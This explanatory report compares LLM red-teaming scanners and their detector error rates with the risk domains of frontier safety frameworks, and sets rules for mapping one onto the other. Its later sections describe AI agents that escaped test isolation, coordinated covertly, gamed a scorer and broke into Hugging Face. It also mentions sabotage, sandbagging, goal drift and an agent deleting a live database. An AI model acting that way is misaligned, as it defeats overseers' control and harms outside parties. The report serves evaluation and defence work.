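Giskard offers an open-source scanner and a commercial service, Giskard Hub. *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025) describes an upgrade to the Hub's scanner, with more than 40 probes that adapt their attacks over several turns of conversation. The table compares the upgraded scanner with garak and two tools from the 2024 study. CWE, in the second column, is a public list of software weaknesses.

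| Tool, version and date | How it groups results | Number of tests | Form of the tests | Test named for a frontier risk domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, as documented for NeMo Auditor in spring 2026 | OWASP, AVID, CWE and others | 178 probes | Mostly single answers | None |
| Giskard Hub, September 2025 to January 2026 | Own categories, some with OWASP codes | More than 40 probes | Conversations with AI agents | "CBRN" |
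| PyRIT 0.2.2.dev0, 2024 | No formal report | Users set their own goals; 330 prompts in the study | Single answers and conversations | None |
| CyberSecEval, 2024 | CWE, for insecure code | 1,008 prompts in the study | Mostly single answers containing code | Cybersecurity, in the tool's own name |

The two rows from 2024 describe PyRIT and CyberSecEval as they were then, so anyone using either today should check the current version. PyRIT also fits poorly in this kind of table because it is closer to a kit for building attacks than to a fixed set of tests. Its coverage depends on the goals its user writes, so two teams could both test a model with PyRIT and have no prompts in common.

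Of the probes in the table, Giskard's "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) has the name that most clearly matches a risk in the frontier frameworks. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* describes the probe as generating messages meant to manipulate an AI agent into discussing or promoting the development of such weapons. This is a much narrower test than checking whether the model could help someone build one.

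The CBRN probe is another test outside the security list. Giskard includes an OWASP code in the name of one category, *Prompt Injection (OWASP LLM 01)*, but not in the name of the category that holds this probe. A buyer who asked only for the OWASP results could miss it.

Promptfoo, another scanner, can group its tests by categories from the EU AI Act. In July 2026, its *EU AI Act* page listed the practices that Article 5 prohibits and the high-risk uses in Annex III. One of those uses is "Critical Infrastructure", which in the Act refers to AI that helps run services such as power and water supplies, so a result under that heading isn't evidence about AI attacking them. DeepTeam, another open-source tool, maps its tests to OWASP, so a reader should ask which edition it follows and how many prompts each category has.

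The number of tests in a scanner is a poor guide to how thorough it is. Version 0.14.8 of Augustus (2026), an open-source scanner, includes more than 210 attacks, about five times as many as Giskard Hub has probes. But an "attack" in one tool might be a fixed line of text, while a "probe" in another might be a long conversation in which the tactics change along the way.

Scanners have fewer tests for agents with tools than for chatbots. Version 0.15.0 of garak, released in May 2026, added a probe called agent breaker, which tests the tools that a target exposes. Rubinlake describes garak's agent testing as limited to this probe. It recommends separate tests for authorisation flaws, which determine how far a misbehaving agent can get.

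### How often detectors are wrong

A well-chosen prompt is useful only if the detector recognises a failure. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu are still the main source of independent figures on detector errors. The 37% error rate in their comparison came from garak's tests for biased content on Command R. The other target models were Llama 3, GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

The researchers tested the detectors only on hand-labelled responses in which the attack had clearly succeeded or failed. This made the labels more reliable but excluded the hard cases, so error rates in ordinary use could well be higher than the ones they measured.

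One Giskard detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model offered to make unethical content. A garak detector expected the text "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful jailbreak because the reply left out the colon. LLM judges made less predictable mistakes. One target refused but then, in the same reply, gave advice on hiding digital tracks, and the judge counted the whole reply as a refusal. In another case, the target properly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but the scanner marked the reply as a failure because it didn't include a reporting mechanism, a requirement the scanner had invented.

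Brokman and colleagues propose that a scanner should not qualify for a category if its detector's accuracy there is below a set threshold, even if the scanner has plenty of prompts for it. This seems right, because more prompts only produce more unreliable results without a working detector.

garak has since begun to measure its own detectors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how developers compare a detector's decisions with a set of labelled replies, some labelled by people and some by LLMs. The sample results file is dated January 2026 and gives 38 as the number of detectors evaluated. Some detectors have no score yet. The main measures are:

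- Precision is the share of detected failures that are real failures.
- Recall is the share of real failures that the detector finds.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall).

garak calls a detector "Excellent" if its F1 is above 0.8. That sounds reassuring, but consider a detector that never raises a false alarm and finds only 70% of the real failures. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.7, so its F1 is 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. It is in the top tier and misses three failures in ten. For anyone reading a clean scan, recall is the figure to look for, because missed failures are what could make the scan look clean.

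### The arithmetic of a clean scan

Suppose a scanner sends 300 independent prompts of one kind and detects no failures. The true rate of detected failures, p, might still be above zero. The chance of detecting none in 300 tries is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1.0%.

Now suppose that the detector catches only 63% of failures, which is how it would perform if every error in the 37% figure were a missed attack. The detected rate is then 0.63 times the true rate, and the upper bound on the true rate is 0.0099 / 0.63, or about 1.6%. Smaller tests give much weaker bounds:

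| Independent prompts, no failures detected | 95% bound with a perfect detector | 95% bound if the detector catches 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| 7 | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| 1 | 95.0% | No useful bound |

A model could therefore pass all seven bullying prompts and still fail on more than a third of similar prompts, even if the detector made no mistakes.

The 1.0% bound holds only if the replies are independent. By default, garak generates ten replies to each prompt and counts every reply, so a score of 300/300 may come from only 30 prompts. A model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again, so ten replies to the same prompt provide less information than replies to ten different prompts. In the worst case, they provide no more information than one reply, and the bound rises to 9.5%. A reader who has the scan log can count the distinct prompts.

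A percentage also means little without a baseline. garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to whether the results have scientific validity, and explains that users cannot meaningfully compare scores from different probes. garak's *Calibration* describes a partial remedy, which is to compare a model's pass rate with those of other recent models. This can show that a target is unusually weak, but if all of the models fail often, a target that fails just as often will get an average grade.

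The 1.6% bound applies only to failures on prompts like the 300 the scanner sent, not to other subjects, longer conversations or new kinds of attack. Many scanner prompts are also old and well known. Rubinlake notes that developers have widely trained their models against the "do anything now" prompts, so passing them overstates how well a model would resist a new attack. Real attackers can choose their prompts and keep trying. Even if they used only prompts like those in the scan, a 1.6% failure rate would give them about five successes in 300 attempts.

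## List the risk domains in frontier safety frameworks

Frontier developers list risks by starting with a possible disaster and working back to what a model would have to do to cause it, whereas OWASP starts with what can go wrong in an application. The developers' lists appear in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a similar list.

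These four documents use similar terms but don't all cover the same risks. For example, Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's main framework has none for manipulation.

In the table, "threshold" means that the document defines a capability level at which stronger safeguards apply. "Monitored" means that the developer studies the risk but has not defined such a level.

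| Document and date | Domain | Status | Evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Threshold | Automated evaluations, with deeper expert testing where needed |
| | Nuclear and radiological; long-range autonomy; autonomous replication; sandbagging; undermining safeguards | Monitored | Threat models and tests still in development |
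| | Persuasion | Absent | None |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | The same argument, for well-resourced attackers |
| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Threshold | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
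| | Automated research and development (R&D) | Threshold | Arguments covering states, company insiders and the models themselves |
| | Cyberattack; manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons; autonomous replication | Absent | None |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D | Threshold | Early-warning evaluations, then a review of the safety case |
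| | Instrumental reasoning | Threshold, which Google calls exploratory | Tests of a model's situational awareness and stealth |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Compulsory to assess, but each provider sets its own levels | Model evaluations, risk modelling and a report to the EU's AI Office |

The three companies wrote their own thresholds and can rewrite them, so the thresholds are less binding than the word suggests. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because, if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's rows therefore list the evidence it thinks every frontier developer should show. The company itself promises a narrower set of measures,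 such as keeping its filters against weapons requests at least as strong as they are now.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the automated R&D threshold. First, if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can make such an argument, it will wait until its own models' risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

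### What OpenAI tracks and what it only studies

OpenAI calls the three domains with thresholds its Tracked Categories. Each has a "High" level, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which also requires them during development.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to become a Tracked Category. A danger can therefore be left out of the Tracked Categories merely because nobody yet knows how to measure it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a research category partly for this kind of reason. A risk's place among the research categories is thus poor evidence that OpenAI considers it minor.

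Persuasion was a tracked category in OpenAI's 2023 framework. OpenAI now addresses it through its rules for model behaviour and restrictions on political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator thezvi objected that the new version of the framework downgraded or excluded key risk areas.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a different list of risks from its Preparedness Framework, with headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. A customer who asks whether OpenAI tracks manipulation could therefore be told yes or no, depending on which document the person replying uses.

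There is also dispute over how much version 2 commits OpenAI to. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits it with taking seriously the risk that a misaligned model does harm inside the company, which the 2023 version barely mentioned. The same review criticizes the sections on safeguards for not giving a level of assurance, meaning how well the safeguards have to work. Without that, a promise to have safeguards is hard to break.

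Press reports in August 2026, such as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), called the coming revision of OpenAI's framework a rewrite, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the word "evolve". OpenAI wants the new text to connect its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment.

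OpenAI's practice had already moved beyond the published text by then. The company had started to require automated monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which covers models' propensities as well as their capabilities.

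Version 2 still appears to be the latest published edition. OpenAI was using that version's thresholds on 1 September 2026, when it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anyone quoting OpenAI's domains should give the version and date, since the promised revision could move a risk from one list to the other.

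### One threshold taken apart

A threshold combines several conditions, and a test that ignores one of them doesn't measure the threshold. For example, the first row of Anthropic's table concerns AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

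The actor is someone with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model that helps such a person might meet this threshold, even if a professor of virology would learn nothing from it. A model that is useful only to the professor wouldn't meet it.

The task covers everything from getting the weapon to using it. If a model gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen but useless advice on spreading it, an assessor would have to judge whether the graduate could manage the rest of the task.

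The word "significantly" is probably the weakest part of the definition because it has no number attached. If a model raised people's success rate in a trial from 10% to 20%, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the help was significant. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

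The frameworks cover only catastrophic damage, which rules out most poisonings. A prompt about poisoning one person therefore falls outside them, even though its subject is relevant.

The second row also specifies an actor, a task, a model capability and a level of harm, but each is different. The actor is a well-resourced team, and Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The task is to design a new agent and see it through to dissemination. The model must be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Although both rows cover chemical and biological weapons, an experiment with undergraduates would reveal little about this threshold.

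Anthropic has also changed which actors its thresholds cover. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with CBRN weapons. It revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, and the current table has no row for radiological or nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is defined differently. As paraphrased in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. The threshold specifies a demanding task but no particular actor or number of deaths, and it concerns how independently the model works rather than how much it helps someone. An evaluator could test this without human volunteers by giving the model a set of hardened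 systems to attack, whereas a test of Anthropic's first threshold has to account for what a person could have done alone.

### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind has the broadest list of the three companies. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a similar risk, from its tracked list five months earlier. Google published three versions of its framework between May 2024 and September 2025, so there may be a newer one.

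The EU Code is a different kind of document. It helps providers of the most capable general-purpose models to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to those providers either way. The Code has four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN risks come from making attacks or accidents with such weapons easier or more damaging.
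- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. The Code leaves them to define their own levels of acceptable risk, so two companies can both comply while setting different limits. For example, each provider's own framework determines how much biological uplift is too much.

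### Where replication, control, research and sabotage appear

Weapons domains are fairly easy to find across frameworks, but risks from a model's own behaviour are harder to find because developers use different names for them and sometimes treat one as part of another.

All three companies now give autonomous replication less weight than they once did. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for it. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt more evaluation but not automatically trigger stricter safeguards, and the current table has no row for it. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that replication at the level it first chose didn't warrant the stricter safeguards. Google's first framework had a level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of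 itself on rented machines, but later versions dropped it. OpenAI once counted replication under model autonomy, a tracked category, and now lists it as a research category. The EU Code mentions self-replication only as one possible source of loss of control.

None of this shows that replication is harmless. Anthropic's explanation is about a particular level of ability in 2024, and models have improved greatly since then.

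*Loss of control* is the Code's term and a heading in OpenAI's Governance Framework. Google covers the same danger under "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out what situation it is in and get around oversight. Google asks whether it can still rule out the model significantly undermining human control. No Anthropic threshold is named for loss of control, but the nearest equivalent is "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which concerns sabotage by systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets.

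AI research sabotage also fits most clearly in that row. The threshold is low, because such systems only need to be plausibly able to carry out the sabotage if directed towards it. No one has to show that any model is inclined to do so. While the risk is only plausible, Anthropic accepts a fairly simple case based on the model's limited abilities. Later, the case would need some combination of code review, internal monitoring, and evidence about both capability and propensity.

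OpenAI has no separate category for sabotage of research. Two of its research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, come close, but a model that secretly spoiled an experiment might not fall under either. In Google's framework, sabotage would have to come under instrumental reasoning. The Code includes deception as a source of loss of control but does not single out deception in research.

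All three companies set a threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI calls it AI self-improvement and Google calls it machine-learning R&D, while the Code again lists it under loss of control, as models "autonomously creating or improving" other models. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation.

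Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. If automation tripled a developer's rate of progress, the developer could pass Anthropic's threshold but still fall short of OpenAI's.

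Anthropic admits that the idea behind the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It clarified the threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, adding that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if everything else slowed by half and AI doubled what was left, progress would look the same as before.

The threshold counts progress that the company expects as well as progress that it observes. In November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. A day later, it determined in a financial filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), who quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because one document is about a single model and the other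 is about where the research is heading.

Crossing such a line doesn't necessarily mean that disaster is close. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### How complete the frameworks are

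A scanner should not be assessed against these documents as if they listed every catastrophic risk. The best reason is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

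The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would still score only 52%, so nearly half of what the criteria covered was missing from every framework.

Those percentages depend on the choice of criteria, and a framework could score poorly because its governance is vague even if it lists every relevant risk. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. But almost every framework it assessed lacked a systematic search for unknown risks, so the lists may be incomplete. Two other common gaps were the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and the lack of capability levels at which development would pause.

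Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic says that its policy isn't designed to be comprehensive and that other policies address other concerns, so the missing row for cyberattack doesn't show that the company ignores the subject. But a team that checked a scan against Anthropic's policy alone wouldn't ask whether it covered cyberattack, and a team that used only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would overlook manipulation in the same way. Combining the four documents covers both risks, but still leaves out any danger that is missing from all four.

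## Compare the two sets by fixed rules

Two careful people can compare the same scan report with the same frontier framework and produce different crosswalks. One matches two entries because both mention "sabotage", while the other reads the definitions and decides they don't match. To avoid this, both people should answer the same questions in writing about every pair of entries before choosing a verdict.

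### Five questions for each pair

The coder (the person doing the matching) first records the taxonomy's edition, the scanner's version, and the framework's version and date. Next, the coder pairs a scan heading with a risk domain if they share an important word, or if any probe under the heading deals with the domain's subject, such as weapons or breaking into computers. The coder then answers five questions about each pair.

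| Short name | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who causes the harm? | An outside attacker, a user, or the model itself |
| Victim | Who suffers it? | The application's owner, or the wider world |
| Measure | What does the test or threshold measure? | An answer, a capability, or a propensity |
| Severity | How bad must the harm be? | Any harm, or a stated minimum |
| Test | Does a test exist? | Yes, if the scan log shows that a probe ran; otherwise no |

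The first four questions each need two answers, one for the scan and one for the framework. The scan's answer comes from its prompts and detector, and the framework's answer comes from the wording of its threshold or definition. Heading names don't count as evidence for either.

Cause is probably the hardest to code, because the same person can be an attacker or a user, depending on whether the AI system is their target or their tool. Someone who tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing other customers' balances is an attacker. Someone who gets the same chatbot to help write a virus for use on strangers is a user, even if it takes a jailbreak. The coder judges cause from the position of the model under test. If that model is an agent that breaks into another company on its own initiative, the cause is "the model itself", even if the other company would call it an attacker.

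A test that scores individual replies counts as measuring answers, even if the scanner collects thousands of replies. Uplift counts as a capability.

Security entries seldom set a minimum severity, while frontier thresholds usually do. A test that covers the same subject as a threshold meets that minimum only if success would be real evidence that the model could cause harm on that scale.

### From the answers to a verdict

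The subject and cause determine whether the two entries describe the same risk. If they do, the victim, measure and severity determine how much of it the scan covers.

| Answers | Coverage verdict |
|---|---|
| A test exists, and the subject, cause, victim, measure and severity all match | Covered |
| A test exists, and the subject and cause match, but the victim, measure or severity doesn't | Partly covered |
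| A test exists and the names share a word, but the subject or cause differs | Same word but a different risk |
| No test exists, or the subject or cause differs and the names share no word | Absent |

Suppose a scan prompts a model to write a computer worm, and the framework tracks large-scale cyberattacks. In both cases a user causes the harm and outsiders suffer it. But the detector scores a single piece of code, while the framework's threshold concerns a capability, and writing a crude worm falls far short of causing a billion dollars of damage. The verdict is therefore "partly covered". If the tool includes the worm test but the team's configuration skipped it, the verdict is "absent".

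Each risk domain gets the best verdict given to any of its pairs. Five pairs marked "partly covered" don't make a domain "covered", because all five may test the same part of the risk.

The rule deliberately allows a partial verdict when the victims differ. A test in which an agent wrecks its owner's files is at least some evidence about control, even if the damage is far from catastrophic, because an agent that ignores its owner's orders might ignore anyone's. A stricter coder could require the victim to match too, and would give fewer partial verdicts. Either rule works if the coder states it at the start and applies it throughout.

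### Words that mislead

The easiest mistake is to match entries because they share a word, and this could happen with three entries in Cisco's taxonomy. In the December 2025 version by Chang and colleagues, these entries describe attacks on an AI system, but frontier developers also worry about what the system does by itself.

| Cisco entry, 2025 | What the attacker does | Frontier concern that sounds similar |
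|---|---|---|
| Sabotage / Integrity Degradation (OB-007) | Corrupts the system's reasoning, memory or data | A model covertly spoils the research it is working on |
| Goal Hijacking (OB-001) | Redirects the system with planted instructions | A model pursues aims that nobody gave it |
| Rogue Agent Introduction (AISubtech-4.1.1) | Slips a hostile agent into a group of agents | An agent escapes its own operators' control |

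The three rows have different causes, so if a scan tests the Cisco entry, the verdict is "same word but a different risk". The sabotage objective includes an entry for Token Theft, presumably of the access tokens that let programs log in. A line reading "Sabotage: no failures" could therefore partly mean that the scanner failed to steal a token, which is unrelated to whether the model would spoil an experiment.

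Cisco's usage isn't unusual. Microsoft (2026) added seven failure modes to its taxonomy for AI agents in June. Its term "Goal Hijacking" also refers to adversarial instructions that redirect an agent.

Cisco has since made room for failures without an attacker. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which announced the second version of the taxonomy about nine months after the first, adds an objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures. It has three techniques:

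- Excessive Agency means that an agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval it should have waited for.
- Goal Drift means that an agent replaces or expands its task without any identifiable outside instruction.
- Reward Hacking means that an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the work.

Cisco still files a case under Goal Hijacking if someone or something, even a poisoned document, pushes the agent off course. This distinction is close to the cause question in the five above, and Cisco draws it because the two kinds of failure need different controls. For the new objective, the cause is the model itself, which matches the frontier concern, but the verdict still depends on what a scanner runs under that objective.

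Like OWASP, Cisco has reused some codes: AITech-2.1 meant Jailbreak in the first version and means Excessive Agency in the second.

OWASP uses Excessive Agency to mean that an application has given its model too much power, while Cisco uses it to mean that an agent has gone beyond its authority. An agent with sensible permissions that skipped a required approval would clearly fit Cisco's definition but might not fit OWASP's. Cisco applies the label to a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. This appears to be the Replit case that Sotiropoulos and colleagues use to illustrate a different category, Rogue Agents.

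Matching by word can also miss a real connection. "Agentic Autonomy Failures" shares no important word with "loss of control" or "instrumental reasoning", although it is the Cisco objective most likely to belong with them. The procedure therefore also matches items by subject.

### What existing crosswalks match

A published crosswalk could save much of this work if it covered the right documents. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. Its summary names MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and documents from two standards bodies, NIST and ISO. None of these is a frontier safety framework.

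According to its documentation, the spring edition of OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* covered 41 vulnerabilities, and its main table had 20 frameworks. These frameworks include a security standard for card payments, an American programme for government cloud services, and two standards for industrial control systems, but no frontier safety framework. OWASP has expanded the crosswalk since then, so anyone who repeats this finding should check the current list first.

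The EU AI Act comes closest to being an exception, because the Code of Practice for the most capable models is based on it. But the crosswalk starts from each vulnerability and lists the controls that address it, so a risk that isn't on one of OWASP's source lists never appears, however many frameworks the crosswalk includes. Adding OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework as a twenty-sixth would show which of its safeguards help against, say, prompt injection, but it would not add a row for biological uplift.

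OWASP also uses "coverage" differently. In its web tool, a team selects the frameworks it has implemented and sees which vulnerabilities those frameworks' controls leave open. The team can upload test results to check this, but it can get a coverage score without sending any prompts to a model.

At least one company, LatticeFlow AI, lists both kinds of document in the same catalogue. It offers Meta's Frontier AI Framework and MITRE ATLAS on demand, but the catalogue doesn't show which of their entries match, so it isn't a crosswalk between them.

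Researchers have compared the security lists with each other in more detail. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, examined 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They presented the work at AMCIS, a conference on information systems. Their method was directed content analysis, in which researchers begin with existing categories and check how well each case fits them. They found substantial but uneven alignment, with three kinds of gap:

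- Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases.
- Some vulnerabilities were specific to one modality, meaning a type of input or output such as text, images or audio.
- Some of the adversary's preparations, a stage for which ATLAS has whole tactics, had no place in the OWASP list.

These gaps matter to a security team that relies on only one of the lists. They don't reveal much about catastrophic risk, because comparing two security lists can only show what one includes and the other omits. The cases also came from ATLAS, so they were unlikely to include a risk that ATLAS doesn't record.

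The same limit applies to claims of complete classification. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts AI threats into nine domains, such as misuse, privacy and supply chain, and classifies all 133 of the 2025 incidents it examined. Like OWASP's incident data, that result leaves out harms that haven't happened yet. The taxonomy also links each domain to types of business loss, such as legal and reputational damage, so it would presumably treat a catastrophe that killed thousands of people outside the business as a legal loss.

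*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, an earlier comparison by the think tank IAPS, found that ATLAS had limited detail on frontier risks and that threat-based approaches covered only adversaries. ATLAS has grown since then, but it still assumes an adversary.

Anyone publishing a new crosswalk can borrow some rules from NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. NIST lists crosswalks to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, if the other document is free to read online, the mapping reflects NIST's framework accurately, and the crosswalk doesn't advertise a product. The last condition is a good one for scanner vendors to follow. The best way to check whether the rules work is to have a second person repeat the mapping. NIST's conditions don't require this, though its staff review each submission.

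### One incident in three records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and shared discoveries on an unauthorised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing them to.

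The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised activity over seven days. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. The effort was pointless because they expected a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make, and many already had answers it would have accepted.

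The table shows one reasonable way to code the incident under each kind of list.

| Record | Entries that fit | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Rogue Agents; Identity and Privilege Abuse; Excessive Agency | The agents acted on their own and went beyond their permitted access | How capable the agents were, and how much harm they could do to outsiders |
| MITRE ATLAS | Initial Access; Credential Access; Privilege Escalation; Lateral Movement | The stages of the break-in, in terms that defenders already use | Why a test turned into an attack, and how likely that is to happen again |
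| Frontier frameworks | Cyberattack; loss of control and its equivalents | What the agents could do, and what they did without instructions | The details that would help another company block the same break-in |

Rogue Agents is the best OWASP match. Goal Hijack is arguable, because OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent stopped because an action seemed unauthorised, and another agent told it to go ahead. To the agent that stopped, this looks like an outside instruction, but it came from within the group. Cisco codes the incident as Reward Hacking combined with Excessive Agency. That seems right for the event as a whole, but a coder looking at a single agent's log could defend a different answer.

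The security company Deepwatch coded the incident with techniques from ATLAS and its parent catalogue, ATT&CK. It entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" in the "intrusion set" field, which normally names a group of attackers. The format worked well for a non-human attacker, but a list of techniques can't record what the agent was originally supposed to be doing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new, but its techniques were not. If so, the ATLAS record leaves out most of what was new about the incident.

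The recorded cause also depends on who records it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face first disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. A coder classifying the incident at Hugging Face would correctly write "outside attacker", while one at OpenAI would write "the model itself" and also be correct. The second answer is the relevant one for a question about the safety of OpenAI's models.

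Even within the frontier frameworks, one domain isn't enough to classify the event. OpenAI (2026) first called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", which puts it in the cyber domain and emphasises capability. By late August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company had concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A record with only the cyber label would omit that conclusion, which concerns propensity.

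Nothing in these accounts suggests 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, the minimum severity in OpenAI's Governance Framework. If the coder applied that minimum to the event itself, the incident would drop out of the frontier record. It makes more sense to apply it to what such agents could do next time, since a near miss can reveal a dangerous ability without causing much damage.

All three records leave out how people responded to the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop adds that a monitoring tool flagged some of this activity on 27 June, but the run continued. Lists of attacks and model risks have no obvious entry for an alarm that people didn't act on.

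The incident also shows why a coder should note the setting of each propensity result. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 tasks in a research setting and 1 of 10,000 in the product. A scan of 300 independent tasks would have about a 95% chance of catching the misbehavior at least once in the research setting, but only about a 3% chance in the product.

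### Checking two coders

The rules are repeatable only if two people who apply them separately get similar results. To check this, both code the same pairs without discussing them. In the simplest version of the check, they count "covered" and "partly covered" as a match and the other two verdicts as no match.

Suppose that two coders judge 40 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: match | Coder B: no match | Total |
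|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: match | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Coder A: no match | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

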